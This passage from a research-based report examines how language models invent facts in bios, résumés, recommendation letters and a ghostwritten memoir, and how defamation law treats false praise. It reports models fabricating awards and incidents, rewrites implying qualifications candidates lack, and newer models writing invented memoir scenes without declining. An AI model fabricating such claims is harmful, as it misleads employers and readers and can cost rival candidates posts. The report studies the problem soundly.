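| 1–2 | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), GPT-5.1 (2), Claude Opus 4 (2) |
| 4–5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro (4), Grok 3 (4), GPT-3.5 (5) |
| 7–9 | 6 | DeepSeek-R1 (7), Kimi K2 (8), Grok 4 (9) |
| 10 or more | 1 | gpt-oss-20b |

Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November and GPT-5.2 made none in December. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, but the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro made four. Monperrus has the impression that smaller models fabricate specific details more often, though he says this needs more research. His own table has exceptions, such as GPT-4o mini, which made no errors while the full GPT-4o made two. Each model wrote only one bio, so differences this small could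 easily be due to chance.

An error count of zero also doesn't show how much the model wrote. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times as long, and made the most. GPT-5 advised the reader to check other sources for accurate and current details. One large Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name. Monperrus agrees, but calls the missing biography a different kind of failure, and the model doesn't appear in his table. He counts false statements but not omissions, so a cautious model isn't penalised for leaving out most of his career.

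### Which of the errors flattered him?

Monperrus groups the errors by topic, such as affiliations or education, but he gives enough examples to also group them by whether they flatter him. The clearest flattering errors are false honours. Grok 3, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-20b all credited him with a highly competitive research grant from the European Research Council. Grok 4 also called him a Distinguished Scientist of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, and credited him with best-paper awards he had not won.

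Six models also credited him with other people's software, including GenProg, Javalanche and PAR. DeepSeek's V3.1 model credited him with RepairThemAll, which his former students had built without him. Grok 3 listed a tool called AstOrGen, an error based on Astor, a tool he did write.

Most of the other errors were neutral. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and several dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Others gave the wrong university, dissertation topic or supervisor. Five made up names for his research group, and Grok 4 said he was interested in photography.

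Of the roughly 44 errors that he attributes to a particular model, about 13 are clearly flattering. The flattering errors come from seven of the 20 models that made errors, and all the false awards come from three. Deciding which errors are flattering takes some judgment, because some readers would be more impressed by the research post at McGill that Gemini 3 Pro invented than by his real one at TU Darmstadt. The list is also incomplete, since the table contains more than 90 errors in total.

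None of the errors he lists makes him look bad. The neutral ones mostly replace a true detail with a false one of the same kind, whereas the awards and tools add to his record. Both kinds of error are what one would expect from models that fill in the usual parts of a researcher's bio. But because the test ignores omissions, it can't show whether models also left out honours he does have.

The test has other limits. It covers only one person, so a model that put a false claim in half of its bios would still have an even chance of scoring zero errors. Monperrus is a researcher with many papers and programs online, which give models far more text to learn from than most people have left. He nevertheless considers himself representative of average people because he isn't famous. No one else checked his judgments. The abstract gives 29 models but the full table has 33, and GPT-4 has eight errors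 in the text but seven in the table, though these discrepancies hardly affect the overall result. More importantly, he tested none of the models that lead the field in late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Developers' tests of questions about people

In 2025, OpenAI published results on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI describes PersonQA as a test that "aims to elicit hallucinations" (quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*), so the error rates are likely to be higher than in ordinary use. According to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

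Several of OpenAI's 2026 cards include no direct successor to PersonQA. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a single test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI measures whether the new model's reply contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones much less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, list only this test under hallucinations.

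This newer test is closer to real use because its conversations come from real users. But OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to produce errors, and they can be about anything, so the results don't show whether a model released in 2026 would do better than o3 on questions about people.

They also don't show how much web search helps. Researchers could test this by having the same model write bios of the same people with search on and off. The 2023 comparison between Perplexity and ChatGPT is a weak substitute because they were different products, and the technology has changed a great deal since then.

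Company figures can also change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the September blog post announcing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first reported a general hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, then changed it to 2% within hours. It also lowered the reported rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

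### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives the same GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 50%. The figure is so much higher partly because the firm looks only at questions the model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions in six fields. An AI system generated them from academic and industry sources.

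The rates for recent models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November:

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
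| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Artificial Analysis also gives each model an overall score, which for both Gemini models matches the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If Claude Opus 5.5 was scored the same way, its score of 48 means that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. It apparently knew more than Carbon but gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

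An older comparison by OpenAI shows that a model can give far fewer wrong answers by declining to answer more often. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. By the measure in the table above, o4-mini guessed on 99% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 33%.

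But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would score 0%, yet be useless for writing bios. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The AA-Omniscience questions test general knowledge and don't ask for bios. A model that rarely guesses on them would plausibly also leave a doubtful prize out of a bio, but the test doesn't show this. There is reason for caution, because when Ravichander and colleagues ranked the older models they tested on bios and on other tasks, the rankings tended to agree but were far from identical.

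### From short answers to promotional text

A model that does well on short questions may still put false claims in a bio, partly because a bio gives it many more chances to be wrong. Min and colleagues found that all three systems were much less accurate towards the end of a bio than at the beginning. They suggest that this is because bios tend to open with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, before moving on to rarer ones, and because early errors lead to later ones. For example, a model that has given someone the wrong job may go on to describe achievements in that job. One-line answers are too short for a test to show either effect. Speaker introductions often put awards and results after the job title, in the later part of the text where these systems were less reliable.

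Short tests may exaggerate the chance that any one claim is false, because quiz writers often pick hard facts, while a model writing a bio can stick to facts it is likely to get right. This may be part of the reason 13 models could write about Monperrus without an error, even though many models often guess on hard questions. Short tests may still underestimate the chance that a whole text contains a false claim. Promotional requests could make false claims more likely, because they call for merits and leave the model less freedom to stick to safe facts. Neither FActScore nor MonperrusBench tests this, since both use a plain request for a biography.

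Even a perfect count of errors would not show how many of them flatter the subject. FActScore and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, both give every claim equal weight. Perplexity misdated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023 instead of 2020. It also called the baseball player Eric Hacker his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he was Pitcher of the Week. Both errors lower the score equally, although only the second would help someone get hired. Perplexity also credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to charity that his Wikipedia page doesn't mention. Min and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate types of error, so the examples can't show how common flattery was.

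The same is true of the counts in MonperrusBench. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o1-mini each made four errors. Gemini got a research group, the year and topic of a doctorate, and an early research post wrong. o1-mini got an affiliation and a research group wrong, and its other two errors credited Monperrus with software that other people had written.

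## What happens when the writer supplies the facts, as for a recommendation letter?

Someone who wants a recommendation letter usually gives the model more than a name, such as a résumé, a list of projects or a paragraph about how they know the candidate. The model then doesn't have to guess where the candidate studied, but models still invent claims when they are given the facts. In experiments on résumés, where researchers can compare every claim with the original, most rewrites contained something the original did not support. The evidence on letters is thinner, because the main studies assessed their tone or quality and did not check their claims.

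### Learning to write more than the notes contain

Researchers faced this problem years before ChatGPT. In *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (2016), Lebret, Grangier and Auli trained a model to write the first sentence of a Wikipedia biography from the article's infobox, the table of facts beside the text. Their dataset, WikiBio, pairs the sentence with the infobox for 728,321 biographies.

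Wikipedia's editors did not write those sentences from the tables, so the two often differ. The average sentence has 26 words and punctuation marks, and fewer than ten of them also occur in the table. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes words like "was", which carry no facts. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019), three people judged whether each table supported everything in its sentence. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained something the table did not support. This figure is approximate because the judges sometimes disagreed about what one can reasonably infer from a table.

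One of these sentences describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. His table gives his instrument and birthplace but no band. Training on many such pairs pushes a model to name a band after "was a drummer in", even when the table doesn't list one. Lebret and colleagues also point out that their training measure penalized a wrong nationality no more than a wrong "a" or "the".

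In one of their examples, the table for Frederick Parker-Rhodes, an English linguist and computer scientist, listed his fields but not his occupation. One version of the model described him as an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. Lebret and colleagues explain that it defaulted to the most common occupation on Wikipedia for people who have died. Their fullest version, which used every word in the table, correctly called him a computer scientist. So even with a table of facts, a model may fill a gap with whatever biographies usually contain.

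The usual scores did little to discourage this. BLEU, a standard measure at the time, compares a model's wording with the human-written sentence. Dhingra and colleagues made up three sentences about Dahlquist to show the effect, and scored them with both BLEU and PARENT, their own measure, which also takes account of the table:

| Description of Dahlquist | Does the table support it? | BLEU | PARENT |
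|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | no | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The sentence that falsely claims membership of a famous band gets the highest BLEU score because it is structured like the sentence about Silkworm. When Dhingra and colleagues told human judges to count any unsupported information as a fault, even if it was true, the judges preferred the best model's sentences to Wikipedia's.

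Dhingra and colleagues measured the mismatch between sentences and tables, but not how much invention it caused. The mismatch can't be the only cause of invention. *ToTTo* (2020) describes a dataset whose human-written sentences stay faithful to their tables, but models trained on it sometimes added words such as "first" and "winning". Both words are flattering, though two examples aren't enough to tell how often models added flattering words.

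Current chatbots learn from far more than infoboxes, but the same mismatch probably affects them. People who write letters and bios include things they know that are not in any notes. If a developer trains a model on short requests paired with good letters, the letters will usually contain details that the requests don't. Unless somebody removes those details, the model learns to add details that its notes don't contain. This is an inference from the older work, and nobody has tested it on a current chatbot's training data.

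### Résumés rewritten to fit a job

The best recent measurements come from résumés. Takano had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of the ten made-up résumés for two job advertisements, three times each, which gave 60 rewrites for every method tested. A second model compared each rewrite with a list of everything the original supported. Besides ordinary instructions, Takano tried strict rules against adding or upgrading facts and, separately, a human check:

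| Method | Rewrites with at least one fault | Faults per rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Strict factual rules | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary instructions, then a human check | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Claude Fable 5, ordinary instructions | 90.0% | 4.65 |

The last row comes from only 20 rewrites. The strict rules removed 86% of the faults while keeping 99% of the original facts, so they helped more than the share of rewrites with a fault indicates. But half of the rewritten résumés still contained something false or exaggerated.

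Takano also added to each advertisement a requirement that the résumé did not meet. With ordinary instructions, 47% of the rewrites implied that the candidate met it. The strict rules cut this to 5% and the human check to 2%. Without any special rules, Claude Fable 5 implied that the candidate met 10.5% of these requirements, so the newer model made this error much less often, even though it still embellished nearly every résumé. The error was most common when the candidate had something close to the missing qualification, as when a rewrite turned marketing experience into employer-branding strategy.

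This is some of the most direct evidence that a request can lead a model to invent an achievement by assuming the person has it. An advertisement that asks for a skill works much like a request to introduce "our distinguished keynote speaker". The rewrites also contained invented claims that no advertisement had asked for, so the request explains only some of the inventions.

In the same experiment, an automated judge scored how well each rewrite suited the job, without considering whether it was true. The rewrites made with ordinary instructions scored 4.88 out of 5, against 4.55 for those made under the strict rules. Takano attributes part of the difference to invented qualifications. A developer who used scores like these for preference training would unintentionally reward invention.

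The human check missed many errors, even though Takano followed a fixed procedure and had a list of every true fact. Takano caught all six invented names and contact details, but only 133 of the 244 new claims that had no basis in the original, and missed nearly half of the dropped qualifiers, such as "basic". With only one reviewer, the exact rates may not carry over to other people. But a manager who skims a draft letter has no list to check it against, and would probably miss more.

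The model exaggerated most for people who had worked in two fields. A résumé that combined graphic design with web development gained 12 inflated roles or responsibilities over 12 rewrites, while one that combined German legal practice with localization, the adaptation of products for other countries, gained 36. In the latter, the model turned legal work into leadership of localization programmes. Takano used only one résumé for each combination, so the pattern needs further testing.

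Indukuri and Agrawal found similar faults in smaller, older models. Without safeguards, the three models they tested on 25 made-up résumés averaged between 2.5 and 5.4 detected errors per résumé. When a software intern with three months' experience and no cloud computing skills applied for a machine-learning job, all three models added cloud skills to the résumé. Another rewrite credited a bank analyst with using vector databases between 2017 and 2019, several years before the date the researchers give for that technology.

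Explicit rules alone reduced the detected errors to zero for one of those models, at its least random setting. This result isn't comparable with Takano's 50%, because Indukuri and Agrawal's software looked for a few specific faults, such as the wrong cloud provider or a technology that didn't exist yet, while Takano's judge looked for any unsupported claim. An instruction not to invent can therefore appear to work perfectly if the check is narrow enough.

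Both studies used fictional candidates and advertisements designed to elicit invented claims, so their rates of invention may be higher than in ordinary use. A model also has more freedom in a recommendation letter than in a résumé, because the letter has to turn facts into a story about a person.

### Letters written from a biography

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, studied letters written with and without supplied facts, mainly to see whether language models describe men and women differently. In the first part, they asked ChatGPT for 120 letters based on little more than a name, sex, age and occupation. One request described Joseph as a 22-year-old male student at the University of California, Los Angeles. The letter said he volunteered on community projects and belonged to engineering clubs. Kelly's description differed only in name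 and sex, and her letter credited her with "exceptional academic performance". Both students are fictional, but a real student's name in the same request would give the model no more evidence of clubs or grades.

In the second part of the study, the researchers supplied biographies adapted from Wikipedia. They changed the names and made male and female versions of each life, so that differences in careers could not explain differences between the letters. This produced 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, a smaller open model. Letters for men were more positive than letters for women and contained more "agentic" language, which presents someone as a leader or a person who gets things done.

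They then looked for hallucinations in these letters as follows:

1. They split each letter into sentences.
2. A separate model compared each sentence with the whole biography and judged whether the biography entailed it, meaning that the sentence must be true if the biography is.
3. They counted every sentence that the biography did not entail as hallucinated.
4. They compared the tone of those sentences with the tone of the full letters.

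ChatGPT's unsupported sentences were more positive and more formal than the full letters for men, and less agentic for women. Wan and colleagues conclude that hallucination amplifies gender bias, but they tested for opposite changes in the two groups. They asked whether the unsupported sentences were more positive, formal or agentic than the full letters for men, and less so for women. The p-value was 1.00 for positivity in the women's letters and for agency in the men's, which in a one-sided test means that the difference was clearly in the opposite direction. So ChatGPT's unsupported sentences were apparently more positive and less agentic for both sexes, and Alpaca's results show the same pattern. The evidence that the full letters favoured men is much stronger, because the researchers compared the men's and women's letters directly.

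For invented praise, it matters more that the unsupported sentences were the positive ones. The test can't separate invented achievements from opinions, though, so this pattern doesn't establish that models invent in order to flatter. No biography entails that someone is "a true joy to be around", so the test counts that sentence as hallucinated, just as it would a false prize. In the draft introduction for Dana Reyes, the fictional pharmacist, it would treat "a dedicated colleague" and "has spoken at national conferences" as the same kind of error.

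Most of the hallucinated passages that Wan and colleagues print are opinions about personality or talent, though one includes a claim that records might confirm or refute, that a man called Jordan represented many organisations. Letters are full of favourable opinions, so sentences that the biography doesn't entail would be more positive than the rest even if the model never invented an achievement. To find out whether the invented facts are flattering, someone would have to examine only the checkable claims.

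Newer models may have less gender bias. In October 2025, Mao, Glenn and colleagues gave GPT-5 thirty pairs of requests for letters to surgical training programmes (*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, 2026). The requests in each pair differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. The letters for men and women were about equally long and had almost the same share of agentic words, 2.15% and 2.11%. Three smaller differences were statistically significant, including more words about communication in the women's letters. But the study compared 30 measures, not counting gendered words, so one or two would probably have been significant by chance. When Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the name Alex for everyone, none of the three differences reappeared, though one new difference was significant.

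The letters were also overwhelmingly favourable, averaging about 97 for both sexes on a scale of emotional tone from 1 to 99. Mao and colleagues used software that counts words, and it counts "prize" the same way whether the prize was in the request or the model made it up. They did not compare the letters with the requests, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5 invents less than the ChatGPT of 2023 did.

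### Letters that doctors preferred

Doctors who apply for specialist training in the United States need several recommendation letters. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025) compared two real letters for each of seven applicants to a family medicine programme with a third that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote from qualifications in the applicant's personal statement. Eight faculty members rated the quality of all 21 letters from 1 to 5, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers had divided the applicants into stronger and weaker groups by the programme's pre-interview scores.

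| Applicants | Human letters | ChatGPT letters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.29 | 4.14 |
| Stronger | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| Weaker | 2.85 | 4.17 |

The bottom two rows are the most worrying, because the human letters scored 0.78 points higher for stronger applicants than for weaker ones, while the ChatGPT letters scored about the same for both groups. Raters were supposed to judge the letter and not the applicant, so this doesn't prove that a committee would misjudge anyone. But committees use letters partly to tell applicants apart, and the quality of the human letters gave some information about the applicant that the quality of the ChatGPT letters did not.

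The change may have occurred because ChatGPT described the weaker applicants' real merits better than busy doctors had, or because it exaggerated them. Snedegar and colleagues mention both possibilities, but they did not check the letters for accuracy, and they call for studies that do. They describe their work as closer to a pilot study, since it covered only seven applicants at one hospital programme.

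Readers may not notice that a machine wrote the text. For *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?*, two surgeons read 22 personal statements for plastic surgery programmes, half of them written by ChatGPT. One surgeon identified the writer correctly 73% of the time and the other 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. They gave the human and AI statements similar scores. Personal statements differ from recommendation letters, though, because applicants write them about themselves. The experiment also didn't test whether the surgeons could spot false claims, which would be harder still for a reader who has never met the applicant.

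AI-assisted letters are becoming more common in real applications. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* reports that AI-detection software flagged 5.6% of letters for applicants interviewed by one programme in the 2022–23 cycle, 5.0% the next year and 17.6% in 2024–25. The first figure is probably mostly false alarms, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, after most applicants for that cycle would have needed their letters. Subtracting it from the 2024–25 figure suggests that about one letter in eight that year involved detectable use of AI. The software can't detect whether the doctor who signed a letter had checked it.

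### What the signer vouches for

A recommendation letter is a form of testimony. The reader accepts it partly because the signer was in a position to observe what it describes. A bio doesn't depend on this, because its dates and prizes can be right even if the writer never met the subject. Snedegar and colleagues describe a letter as a professional endorsement that reflects the relationship between a teacher and a trainee.

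So a letter can be false even when every fact about the candidate is true. Suppose Reyes asks her manager for a letter. The manager joined the hospital in 2022 and gives a model Reyes's résumé, which correctly lists the 2019 move to barcode dispensing. The model writes, "I watched her lead the change with great patience." Reyes did lead the change and may well have been patient, but the manager was not there to see it. Someone who checks the letter against the résumé will find the project and may never think to ask when the manager arrived.

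Comparisons raise the same problem. Though phrased as an opinion, "One of the three best pharmacists I have supervised" implies that the manager has supervised many pharmacists and ranked them in some way. Nothing in a résumé can support that. Only the signer can supply this information, along with how long they have known the candidate, how closely the two worked together and whether they would hire the candidate again.

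In the medical experiment, no recommender supplied facts. The researchers told ChatGPT to act as a physician with a certain amount of experience and gave it qualifications from the student's own personal statement, so everything in the letter about the student comes from either the student or the model. A committee that reads it as a doctor's independent view will count the student's claims twice, once in the statement and once in the letter. The same double counting can happen when a professor asks a student for a list of achievements and has a model turn it into a letter, even if the model adds nothing false.

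The signer can fix such a draft by deleting anything they did not see and adding their own observations. Snedegar and colleagues also urge doctors to review, personalise and validate AI drafts. A signer who skips this vouches for observations that nobody made, which can harm the reader and may expose the signer to legal claims.

The most persuasive part of a letter is often a specific incident, such as the night a trainee stayed late to help a frightened patient. Résumés rarely include one, so a model that has only the résumé must do without one, ask for one or make one up. None of the studies of letters counted invented incidents, but an audit of a memoir did something similar.

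### A memoir checked against the records

In July and August 2025, the writer Heather Renze used OpenAI models to draft a gift book of 366 short entries, one for each day of the year. Each entry told a story from her life in the first person and drew a lesson from it. The models received a template, two sample entries that contained some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records. In Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, she reports how the stories held up against two memoirs, her published writing, transcripts of her talks and other sources. An AI auditor gave the main scene of each entry one of four verdicts:

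| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | the records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | real people or places, but an unsupported scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | nothing in the records to connect it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | the records show that something in it is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Altogether, 96.7% of the entries failed verification, but some of those could still be true, because people don't record most of what happens to them. Renze therefore uses the word "fabricated" only for the 5.2% that the records contradict. The true share of false scenes is probably far higher, because the models had no access to the events they described. A model could be right only by luck about a conversation with a particular colleague at two in the morning.

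The contradicted share is also too low because the auditor judged only the main scene of each entry. The auditor repeatedly found Renze's role at the software company Evernote, where she was employee number eight, inflated. A keyword search found at most five entries with this error, and none of them is among the 19 that the auditor marked as contradicted. An entry could exaggerate her job in passing and still receive a milder verdict for its main scene.

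The audit lists nine recurring errors, though Renze later confirmed that one of them, about her education, was true. Three of the other eight clearly make her more impressive: a bigger role at Evernote than she had, a career as an ocean sailor and a keynote speech delivered on Antarctica itself. Others gave her children she doesn't have, a car accident in adulthood and the wrong medical treatment. An inspirational memoir needs hardship as well as success, and the models supplied both, which fits the idea that models imitate the kind of text they are asked for.

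The verdicts are uncertain, because a model assigned them and Renze settled only four points. Two more AI raters each judged a sample of 60 entries, and they agreed with the original auditor 95% and 98% of the time on whether an entry was verified. But almost every entry failed verification, so a rater who failed them all without reading any would have agreed about as often.

On the choice among all four verdicts, the raters matched the auditor 63% and 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for the agreement one would expect by chance:

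$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave out the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the first rater, $p_o$ was 0.633 and $p_e$ was 0.402, so kappa was 0.39, which researchers usually call fair. The second rater's kappa was 0.57, or moderate. Most of the disagreement was over whether an entry was weak or unverified. One entry was the claim that Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She did work there, but there is no record of the hours, and the rules did not make clear whether a real employer was enough to make the entry "weak".

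Renze also repeated the experiment with 2026 models on 60 of the days. Given the original instructions and no records, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed verification on all 60. This is unsurprising, since the template required a personal story and the models had no facts to base one on. But it shows that these newer models still wrote the entry instead of refusing.

In another version, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and was told to use only what they supported and to say when it lacked information. Ten of the 60 entries passed, so the failure rate fell to 83.3%. Supplying facts helped, but apparently much less than one would hope.

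However, the 83.3% figure combines invention, poor searching and possibly some entries that told no story, and the published totals don't separate them. A simple keyword search chose the excerpts by matching words in the day's quotation, so some of them may have contained nothing that could become a story. The raters also saw only excerpts, and may have failed some true scenes because the search missed the evidence. They also had to mark an entry as unverified if it made no checkable claim. If GPT-5.4 followed its instructions and wrote a reflection with no story, the entry counted as a failure, just as an invented scene would.

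All of this concerns one person whose life is unusually well documented. Most people who ask for a letter have no memoirs to check it against, and the signer's memory may be the only record of what the signer saw.

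## Who is harmed by false praise, and what does the law say?

Crediting someone with a prize they didn't win can damage their reputation for honesty, mislead an employer and deprive a better-qualified candidate of a job. The law covers these harms unevenly. People who sue over false AI statements usually sue for defamation, but defamation law protects reputations from damage, and invented praise improves a reputation, at least at first.

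### Who loses

Suppose the colleague reads out the draft introduction for Dana Reyes, the fictional pharmacist, including the claim that errors fell by 40%. A listener from the hospital's quality office knows that nobody measured such a fall. Speakers usually supply their own bios, so the listener will probably conclude that Reyes made the number up. Reyes can correct it from the stage and embarrass her colleague, or keep quiet and appear to confirm it. The consequences are more serious in a job application. An employer who finds a false degree may withdraw the offer, and the applicant will have trouble blaming a chatbot because she submitted the document herself.

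False praise harms readers who rely on it. A hospital that hires a pharmacist for an invented qualification pays for a skill she doesn't have, and her patients may be harmed more than the hospital is.

If the hospital had only one post to fill, another applicant missed out on it. That applicant never sees the letter, so he can't find out that a false award decided the outcome. People with real awards may lose as well, because once committees learn that drafts often contain invented awards, they have reason to discount every award.

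The error can also spread after the event. If the organisers post the introduction online, a journalist or a chatbot with web search may find it and repeat the 40%. The figure will then appear on several pages that all go back to one draft, and anyone who checks it will find what looks like confirmation.

### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent examples of invented praise come from people who checked what models wrote about them. Three models credited Martin Monperrus with a European research grant he had not won, and Heather Renze audited her gift book and found that it inflated her role at Evernote. Neither example shows that anyone lost a job or a place because of the false praise.

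Well-documented cases of such losses are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because someone who benefits from a false award has little reason to complain, the employer may never check it, and the rival doesn't know about it.

False accusations are easier to trace than false praise because the victim notices the effects. Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini model had put the false claims at the top of the search results. If the company's account is right,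 customers made expensive decisions based on a false AI statement. An employer could rely on a false award in the same way, but the person credited with it would have less reason to look for the cause.

### Why defamation law fits poorly

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation must generally prove four things, which Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's survey of AI cases, lists as follows:

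- The defendant published the statement to a third party.
- It was a false statement of fact about the person suing.
- The defendant was at fault, for example through carelessness.
- The statement harmed the person's reputation.

An invented prize is false, but harm to reputation is hard to show in a defamation claim because a reader who believes in the prize will think more of the subject. There is a similar obstacle in England and Wales, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*.

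A statement can defame someone through what it implies, so a subject could argue that a bio with a false medal suggests, to anyone who knows the truth, that the subject lies about medals. That would be a damaging accusation. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements, which Judge Adams (2026) lists in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Most concern sexual misconduct or other crimes, but one is that he had "stolen valor" by falsely claiming military service.

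But the argument works only if readers discover that the medal is false and assume the subject was responsible for it. The subject would need to find such readers and show that they now thought less of him. None of the main AI cases tests this theory. Defamation law helps the employer and the rival even less, because the bio contains no false statement about either of them.

### Spahn v. Julian Messner

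The closest precedent for invented praise is a 1960s lawsuit over *The Warren Spahn Story*, a children's book about the famous baseball pitcher. Milton Shapiro wrote the book, and the firm Julian Messner published it without Spahn's permission.

According to Judge Keating (1967) in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.*, Shapiro never interviewed Spahn, his family or any player who knew him, and relied mainly on newspaper and magazine clippings that he rarely checked. He made up conversations, incidents and thoughts in his accounts of Spahn's childhood, relationship with his father, courtship, marriage and military service.

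One of them was a Bronze Star, a US military decoration. The Army told Shapiro that Spahn had not earned the medal in combat in the Second World War. It added that its records were not perfectly accurate, and that if Spahn said he had won the medal, he probably had. Spahn had never said so, but Shapiro still credited him with the medal.

Spahn sued under a New York privacy statute, so he did not have to prove damage to his reputation. The statute forbids using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. Judges had long exempted news, history and factual biography, including biographies with accidental or superficial mistakes. The trial judge decided that this book was fiction, banned its publication and awarded Spahn $10,000.

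An appeal court unanimously upheld the judgment in 1965. Justice Breitel wrote that it made no difference to liability that the book flattered Spahn, and he gave three reasons:

1. Flattery may make someone look more ridiculous than the facts would, at least to people who know enough of the truth.
2. A person may feel strongly about not appearing in an exaggerated light.
3. It may be hard to decide what counts as flattering.

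All three reasons apply to a bio written by a chatbot. The first concerns readers like Reyes's listener from the quality office. The second doesn't depend on readers, so it would protect a modest person even if the audience believed every word. The third comes up whenever someone tries to count flattering errors, such as the McGill post that a model invented for Monperrus.

Breitel agreed that the damages should be modest because the book praised Spahn and because Spahn had long allowed others to exploit his fame. He also saw no reason for punitive damages, since the defendants sincerely believed that they were entitled to publish. He wrote that publishers could either ask for the subject's written consent to invent material or stick to the facts.

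New York's highest court also upheld the judgment, but the US Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Time, Inc. v. Hill*, which had just limited such privacy claims to protect free speech. In 1967 the New York judges voted four to two to keep both the ban and the award, but they now required a public figure to show that the account contained "material and substantial falsification" and that the defendants knew of it or recklessly disregarded the truth. Spahn easily met this test because the defendants admitted that Shapiro had invented dialogue and incidents. They argued that children's biographies needed such inventions, but Keating treated this as an excuse for knowing falsehood rather than a denial of it.

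Judge Bergan dissented, and the chief judge joined him. Bergan thought a public figure should have no claim over fiction that had not hurt him and was not meant to. Shapiro seemed to think his inventions were consistent with Spahn's life and possible or even likely. Bergan also feared the press would become less free to discuss public figures.

The two sides disagreed about whether people should control how others tell their life stories even when the story does no harm. Bergan's view is easier to accept for a children's adventure story than for a professional bio. An invented conversation between a pitcher and his father is unlikely to affect whether anyone hires him, but employers do hire people because of degrees and awards. His rule also allows claims by subjects who can prove harm, such as someone who lost a job when an employer discovered a false degree.

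Even the majority's decision doesn't establish that a single false honour is enough for a lawsuit. Keating mentioned the Bronze Star only in a footnote, and the case concerned a book full of inventions. A court might dismiss one false prize in an otherwise accurate bio as a superficial mistake.

### Fault when a model writes the draft

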